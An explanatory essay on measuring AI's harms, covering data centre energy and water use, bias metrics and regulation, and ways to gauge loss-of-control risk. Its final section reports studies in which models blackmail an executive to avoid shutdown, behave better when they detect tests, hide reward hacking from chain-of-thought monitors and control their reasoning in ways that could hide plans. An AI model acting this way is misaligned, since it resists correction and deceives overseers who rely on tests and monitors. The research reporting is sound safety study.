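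The agency also estimated that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' current electricity consumption. Data centres use most of their electricity for other things, including ordinary online services, training models and much heavier uses of AI. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

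A small share of energy-intensive prompts can greatly increase total energy use without changing the median. If one in every 100 of the imagined prompts used 1,000 times as much energy, the yearly total would rise from 0.88 to about 9.6 TWh, but the median would still be 0.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few demanding prompts can make the mean unrepresentative of typical use. But estimating the yearly total requires the mean, which Google did not publish.

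Forecasts of total consumption are much less precise than measurements of consumption per prompt. The IEA estimates that data centres accounted for 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, and expects their use to roughly double by 2030, to 950 TWh, or about 3% of demand. For the United States, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. The full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

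Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used industry shipment data to estimate how many servers were running, then multiplied by assumptions about how much power each one draws, rather than adding up meter readings. One scenario assumes that servers answering users' prompts draw more power when idle and spend more of their time working. These two changes alone add 133 TWh to the projection for 2030, more than two-thirds of what all American data centres used in 2024.

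An earlier IEA projection used a broadly similar method and put American use in 2030 at only about 430 TWh. Careful estimates of American use therefore differ by more than 200 TWh, even though the small quantity in this debate has a figure with two decimal places.

### A figure that was 1,000 times too high

One widely repeated comparison was wrong because of a mislabelled unit. *Empire of AI* (2025), a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao, reported that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use over 1,000 times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

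The claim that Google's plan allowed for 1,000 times as much water as the residents used must contain an error. The plan allowed for 169 litres per second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. If the residents had used a thousandth of that, each would have used about 170 mL a day, less than a glass of water.

Andy Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* challenged the comparison in November 2025. Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, DC, and had spent months disputing claims about AI's environmental effects. After Hao sent him her source material, he became confident that a key number was 1,000 times too large. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao accepted this and thanked him publicly. In her correction, Hao (2025) explained that a government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres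 each).

With the unit corrected, the residents used about 170 litres each per day, and the data centre's allowance was about equal to their combined use. Masley put the data centre's likely consumption at 0.22 times the residents' use and about 3% of the municipal system that supplies them. This estimate is lower than the allowance because of further assumptions, not because of the unit error.

The comparison was based on records, so a sceptic could trace the mistake to a document and persuade the person who had repeated it. An expert's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI can't be checked this way. But the correction came after the book had reached a large audience. Even by the corrected figure, a single industrial site had permission to draw as much water as 88,000 people use, which would worry many residents, especially in a drought.

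### National shares and local effects

Data centres use a small share of the United States' freshwater. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes a calculation by Masley that they consumed about 0.2% of it in 2023. The share depends on how much indirect use is counted. Direct use alone, 17.4 billion gallons that year, would be about 0.04% of Masley's national total, and adding all 211 billion gallons of indirect use would raise it to about 0.5%.

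Masley attributes the alarm to people finding large numbers frightening without context. He argues in *The AI water issue is fake* that readers compare a data centre's water use with their own use at home, when they should compare it with that of other industries. This fits Hsee's finding that people struggle to judge an unfamiliar quantity on its own. Masley estimates that making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million chatbot prompts.

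The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) replies in *AI and the Water Wasting Machine* that a small quantity can still be a waste. He imagines a machine that uses drinking water to spin a wheel connected to nothing. The fact that other industries use more water would not justify the machine, and people who buy jeans, which take a lot of water to make, could criticise it without hypocrisy. Boyd does not claim that chatbots are as useless as the wheel, but he argues that comparisons of volume leave open whether AI is worth the water it uses. People are often arguing about that question, and more accurate measurements of water use would not settle it.

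Residents near data centres have a more practical objection, which concerns their local water supply. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, called data centres' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive" in an email to the Associated Press. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports his view that a single large campus can strain a small municipal supply. In The Dalles, where data centres account for nearly 40% of consumptive use, the effects of a dry year would be felt long before they showed up in the national average.

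Yearly totals can also understate the strain on water utilities, which must build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling systems and garden sprinklers are all running. A data centre that uses little water over the year may still force a utility to buy bigger pipes and pumps if it uses a lot at that peak. But taking a large share of the water supply does not necessarily damage a river or aquifer, and studies of data centres' effects on rivers and aquifers are much rarer than figures for gallons used.

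Data centres' electricity use is also geographically concentrated. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that they could use more than 20% of the electricity in seven American states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, by 2030 (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. The IEA points out that where a grid has spare capacity, a steady new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of power stations and lines. Prices are more likely to rise where supply is already tight and the utility has to build more capacity. Developers also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at first. If a utility builds for 500 megawatts and the data centre draws only 200, other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity.

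PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power stations to guarantee future supply. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of those guarantees for 2025–26. The monitor reached this figure by modelling the grid without the data centres' demand, so it is less certain than a billed amount. The added cost can harm people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre, which water use rarely does.

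Some residents object more to having no say than to any particular effect. Nancy Antunes, a retired woman in Massachusetts, told the Associated Press that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community", an objection that a low national share of water use does not address.

### American opinion in 2026

Americans' views of data centres worsened quickly during 2026. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. The second, of 10,548 adults, ran from 20 July to 9 August.

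| Percentage who think data centres are mostly bad for… | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30 | 49 | 19 |
| The environment | 39 | 54 | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| The area's tax revenue | 12 | 21 | 9 |

Concern about quality of life, which has no standard unit, rose the most. Opinion also worsened on jobs and tax revenue, where the case for data centres is strongest. People seem to have become more negative about data centres in general, with no sign that they were responding to figures about one particular effect.

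In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that concern grew most among people aged 18 to 29, rising from 38% to 60%. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, compared with about four in ten Republicans, but most people in both parties wanted to limit the number of new data centres and make them pay for upgrades to the grid.

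Opposition is stronger when people are asked about their own area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, found that 71% opposed building a data center locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Fewer people, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey, even though nuclear power topped the public's ranking of risks in Slovic's research in the 1980s.

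Opposition is even stronger at local government meetings. At hundreds of these meetings, 90% of public comments opposed new data centres, according to an analysis covered in *New report claims 'America hates data centers'* (Udinmwen, 2026). Local officials hear these comments directly, although the speakers are not a random sample of the public.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment to test what would change people's minds, which polls cannot show. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one or none at all. The positive message described how AI can save energy in buildings. The negative one described AI's own energy use, comparing it with that of whole countries. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, but the source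 made almost no difference.

Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive message raised the rating by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by about 29. The negative message had a smaller effect on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, raising it by about 5 points on a similar scale from a starting average of 42, perhaps because many participants already supported regulation.

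The negative message also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, although it was not about AI's wider dangers. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about loss of control, so the result is only a hint that concern about energy might spread to other AI risks.

### Rules on reporting, rates and construction

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. The EU publishes aggregate figures but keeps those for individual sites confidential, so residents may still be unable to find out how much a nearby data centre uses. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to make data centres report their water use to their water suppliers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

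American regulators have gone further on electricity rates. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved terms that require large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and draws 40 would pay for 85. This leaves less of the cost for households if demand is lower than expected.

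An Oregon law from the same year puts data centres that can use more than 20 megawatts into a separate customer class, so that regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. Virginia's regulators approved a similar class for the utility Dominion Energy. It starts in 2027 and covers customers that need at least 25 megawatts.

Some local governments have stopped approving data centre projects. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a proposed site near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Other towns and counties followed, and the National League of Cities now tracks local action. Lawmakers in several states proposed statewide pauses in 2026, and a bill in Congress, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would impose a national one.

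An electricity rate class needs a threshold in megawatts and a meter to enforce it, but a construction ban only requires an official to recognise a data centre. Governments can therefore use a ban, the bluntest response to data centres, to address harms that nobody has measured, provided that there is something physical to ban.

### Whether the figures or the concern came first

Americans became worried about data centres long after detailed estimates of the centres' electricity use were available, so measurement alone does not explain the concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency sent Congress one such estimate in 2007, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has published several since. For most of that time, few people outside the industry paid attention. The backlash came when companies began to build much larger data centres in many more places.

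Public concern has not followed the size of measured harms either. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that only about three in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll were highly concerned about the environmental impact of air travel or meat production. Scientists have published carbon figures for flights and beef for decades, and aviation emits several times as much carbon dioxide as data centres. The energy needed for a typical chatbot prompt was falling quickly as worry about AI's environmental impact grew.

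Higher electricity bills and noise are more likely to have started the opposition to data centres. In an August poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 37% of people chose higher electricity costs as their main worry about a nearby data centre, while 13% chose water use. People can notice a higher bill or the noise of cooling fans without expert measurements. In Cerrillos, residents had been fighting Google's plan for years before the mistaken comparison appeared in Hao's book, so that number cannot have started their campaign.

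But figures and claims about them can strengthen or weaken existing concern. Brodeur and colleagues changed opinion with a few paragraphs of negative text. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, found a net swing of 31 points towards data centres when voters learned that modern ones recycle water (*Data Centers*, 2026). Neither result isolates the effect of a number. The Rainey Center's message could reassure people without any figure, and Brodeur and colleagues did not compare their text with a version that made the same points without numbers.

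Concern has also created demand for measurement. An electricity bill shows a household's total but not how much of any increase is due to data centres, so a resident who suspects a connection needs an expert to calculate it. The lawsuit over Google's water figures in The Dalles began because a newspaper asked for them. Officials who want a more precise policy than a construction ban need such figures to decide who pays and how much.

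## Bias metrics in AI regulation

Residents campaigned against data centres before they had good figures for water or electricity use, whereas measurements of bias in AI systems helped start the public argument about it. Lawmakers later wrote rules around similar figures. In 2025, British and American officials turned away from the subject, although nobody had shown that the measured differences had gone. Bias is therefore a useful test of whether measuring a problem helps keep officials' attention on it after helping to put it on the agenda.

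### The COMPAS score

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Some American courts consult it on matters such as bail. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, introduced the score through two people arrested in Florida for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

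*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the statistical analysis published with the story, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |

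Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. These figures were correct, as were the ones Northpointe was responding to.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall. Their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

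In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% in Microsoft's case. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The contrast suggests that publishing a company's error rate pushed it to improve, though the researchers had not chosen the companies at random and some might have improved anyway.

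Campaigners also cited the audits in a wider argument about facial recognition, which San Francisco barred its police from using in 2019. Many of them objected mainly to surveillance, and equal error rates would not have satisfied them, because software that recognises all faces equally well is better at surveillance.

### Why a bias figure depends on a choice

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Four quantities describe how a risk score performs for any group:

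- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- *FPR*, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- *FNR*, the *false negative rate*, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

Anyone who knows three of them can calculate the fourth:

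*FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people reoffend, and the score rates 300 of them high-risk. Those 300 are 60% of everyone rated high-risk in the group, so the score also gives a high-risk rating to 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%.

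In the other group, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them. At the same PPV, it also flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or about 17%. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other, even though a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both.

A developer could raise the lower false positive rate to 40% to match the other group's. With the same false negative rate, the score would then produce 280 false positives in that group, and only 39% of that group's high-risk ratings would be correct. A judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret a "high risk" rating. The conflict would disappear only if the groups had equal base rates or the score predicted perfectly.

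In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed and COMPAS came close to equal positive predictive value (PPV) for the two groups, its error rates had to be unequal. Whether that inequality hurts people depends on how officials use the score. A high rating harms a defendant if it leads to a longer sentence, but it may help if it leads to a place on a support programme.

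The base rates are also open to question. The data record new charges rather than new crimes, so if the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the figures partly measure policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. This inflated the reoffending rate but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates behind the headline finding. An outsider could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, much as Masley did with the water figures for Cerrillos. The disagreement about fairness is harder to settle, because people who accept all the numbers can still disagree about which ones should be equal across groups.

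### New York City's bias audits

New York City made one such choice in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor each year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

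*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group*

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a practice may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply in full, though the result might help someone sue under another law.

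*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output heavily enough, and employers judge that for themselves. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance* because the absence of an audit may mean that an employer is disobeying the law, that it falls outside the law or that it has no such tool.

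Employers also have a reason not to publish bad audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. If employers with bad results withhold them, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study's audits were above 0.8.

New York City did little to investigate compliance with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025, state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance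 at the same companies. The law was hard to enforce despite its precise bias metric because its scope was vague.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach distinguish a concept that can't be observed directly, such as discrimination, from the quantity used to measure it. A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it names. One of their examples is hospital software that used patients' past medical costs to measure their need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs even when it predicted costs accurately.

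An impact ratio has the same kind of gap because it compares outcomes without comparing the applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women advance, so the ratio is 1. If the women were better qualified on average, a fair process might have advanced more of them. Conversely, a ratio of 0.7 might reflect a real difference in relevant experience. The ratio also cannot show whether a recruiter rejected a particular woman because she was pregnant.

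Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found further gaps. The law does not require results for age or disability. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors usually cannot tell how including these applicants would have changed the result. Suppose that, in the example with a ratio of 0.8, another 20 applicants did not state their sex and none advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.67.

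For tools that score applicants, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer with ten interview slots cares about the top ten scores. Half the men and half the women could score above the median, making the shares equal, even if all ten of the highest scores belonged to men. Auditors also test each tool in isolation, although a manager's later decision may add to a bias or correct it.

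The audits are still useful despite these gaps, because a very low ratio is a good reason to investigate. However, a high ratio is weak evidence of fairness, and early news coverage of the law encouraged people to treat it as proof. An employer that did so would be repeating BP's mistake with injury rates, although the ratio is much closer to the harm than BP's measure was.

### Britain drops bias from an institute's remit

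Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to address risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

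Ministers and critics disagreed about how much this changed. Kyle said in a statement published by UK Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on deciding what counted as bias. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Yet in early 2024 the institute had published a case study on bias in career advice from language models. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

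The country's best-known AI testing body would no longer concentrate on bias, but the government continued some work on it. In his letter, Kyle left that work to his own department, which was funding research through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The institute kept a subject that is much harder to measure. Kyle wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them, and that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks". He gave this uncertainty as a reason for studying the risks. This is nearly the opposite of the McNamara fallacy, in which officials assume a risk is small because there is no number for it.

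### The United States turns against disparity rules

The US federal government opposed some efforts to reduce measured disparities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on *disparate impact*, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The four-fifths rule is a way of spotting such results. Employers could still calculate an impact ratio after the order, but they had less reason to fear that a federal agency would act on it.

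Officials also used "bias" to mean a lack of truthfulness or ideological neutrality. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards for both. In Executive Order 14365, issued that December, the president warned that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could "force AI models to produce false results", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides such state laws.

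The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement arguing that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that federal law overrides Colorado's act where the two conflict. Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) objected that the proposal offered no serious argument for the claim that federal law overrides the act.

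Chouldechova's identity helps explain how the two sides could argue without addressing each other's point. If base rates differ, equalising a score's error rates means changing some predictions that were accurate in Northpointe's sense. People who define bias as inaccuracy will see the correction as a new bias. But the argument from truthful outputs assumes that the system predicts the right thing. The hospital software could have forecast costs accurately and still been misleading about illness. Colorado's original act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, but did not prescribe any fairness measure.

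Work on AI safety lost official support too. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Joe Biden order that covered both discrimination and the most capable models, and that June his administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. A federal framework of March 2026 proposed to stop states from enforcing restrictions on either subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The campaign was against AI regulation in general, so having better metrics did not protect the rules on bias.

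### State and European rules in late 2026

Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the company xAI sued in April 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, and the governor signed a new law in May. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts the old duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with the new law's emphasis on informing people.

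The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from January 2027 to decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a company turns someone down with the help of an automated system, it must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the first year.

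PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. The new law gives rejected applicants a chance to have the decision reversed, which a published impact ratio does not. It also leaves existing discrimination law in place. But it does not require anyone to compare results between groups, and a person who sees only their own rejection cannot detect a pattern. The final rules were still unsettled in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses had only a non-binding promise that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

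Other states kept rules against unequal results. An Illinois law, in effect since January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Under California rules from October 2025, an employer's testing for bias can count as evidence in its defence.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many that employers use, to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to do this, which addresses one cause of the gaps in New York's audits. The Act does not specify a fairness measure. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into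 Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### How much protection the numbers gave

Officials in London and Washington changed their priorities without being prompted by any new measurement. Having error rates was not enough to prevent this, because an error rate does not establish who should reduce it or whether unequal results are wrong. This counts against a strong version of premise 2, in which measured issues reliably get more attention than unmeasured ones. In Britain, for example, the institute stopped focusing on bias and kept studying risks whose extent Kyle said nobody knew.

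A weaker version of the argument still holds. Without ProPublica's COMPAS figures and those from Gender Shades, concern about bias might have lost support sooner or never gained it. But ProPublica also had the story of Borden and Prater, and the face-recognition companies in Gender Shades had reputations to protect. The history of the two projects does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

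Bias metrics have lasted best where people outside the executive branch can use them. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The president can tell federal agencies not to bring disparate impact cases, but he cannot repeal the statute by executive order, so workers can still sue. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose screening software he says helped keep him out of more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a month after Trump's order, a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

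## How far loss of control can be measured, and how that shapes safety work

There are many indirect measures of loss of control but no direct one. Premise 3 is right that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, but researchers can now measure several of the conditions for one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named three in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a *misaligned* goal (one that the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

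### Training computation

Legislators' usual proxy for capability is the amount of computation that goes into training a model. For a language model, a common approximation is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most advanced models.

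An official can apply such a threshold before anyone has used the model, but the link between computation and capability keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 models have improved less from increases in size and more from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, or from extra computing power when the model answers. A model can therefore become much more capable without a larger initial training run.

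Training computation also doesn't measure the environment a model will run in. Bengio and colleagues list three features of that environment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the model can act through and what permissions it has. A customer service chatbot has few chances to copy itself to another computer, while the same model with access to cloud computing has many. Companies could count how many of their agents have permission to run code or move money, but neither the European nor the Californian threshold depends on such a count.

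Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. This makes the threshold a reasonable way to choose which models to examine.

### Experts' probability estimates

The probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be computed, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions about catastrophe.

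| How likely is it that… | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI will cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances will cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from a failure to control AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, which includes it, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that mentioning a particular route to catastrophe made catastrophe seem more likely. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

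Careful forecasters disagree too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

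The institute could later check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so, but their errors about mathematics do not show which group's extinction forecasts are more accurate. Surveys like these are useful for measuring what people believe about the risk, but the spread of answers is a reason to distrust any single one.

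### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Task length is a better-grounded measure. METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

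*success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)*

- *t* is the time that a skilled person needs for the task.
- *h* is the model's time horizon.
- *s* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

With a horizon of 60 minutes and *s* equal to 1, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Those figures are close to METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. For an employer who needs 80% reliability, the model's horizon would therefore be 15 minutes, even if a headline reported an hour.

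METR soon ran short of hard enough tasks. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. This proxy for a hard-to-measure risk also relies on tasks with clear goals, which a program can usually score. Models may do worse on work where success is harder to define.

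A longer horizon matters for loss of control because an agent would probably need to complete a long series of steps to escape oversight and stay free of it. But the horizon measures only whether an agent could complete such a series, not whether it would try.

### Tests of how models behave

To find out what models try to do, researchers put them in situations that tempt them to misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

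That percentage does not apply to ordinary offices, because the researchers built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and most users never create anything like it. Estimating the probability of blackmail in real use would also require knowing how often real situations resemble the test.

In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, tests will make them look safer than they are.

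Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. They describe an *evaluation gap*, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks after release. They also found too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and tendencies of current models would grow into a loss-of-control risk. Some dangers may come from a combination of capabilities, which testing each one separately could miss.

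Many developers look for warning signs in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. One sign is a plan for *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on the chain of thought cut hacking-related language by 61%, while solutions with signs of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

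Researchers also can't measure an ability until someone builds a test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling the content of its chain of thought, an ability that could help a model hide its plans. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that revealed it.

### Counting incidents

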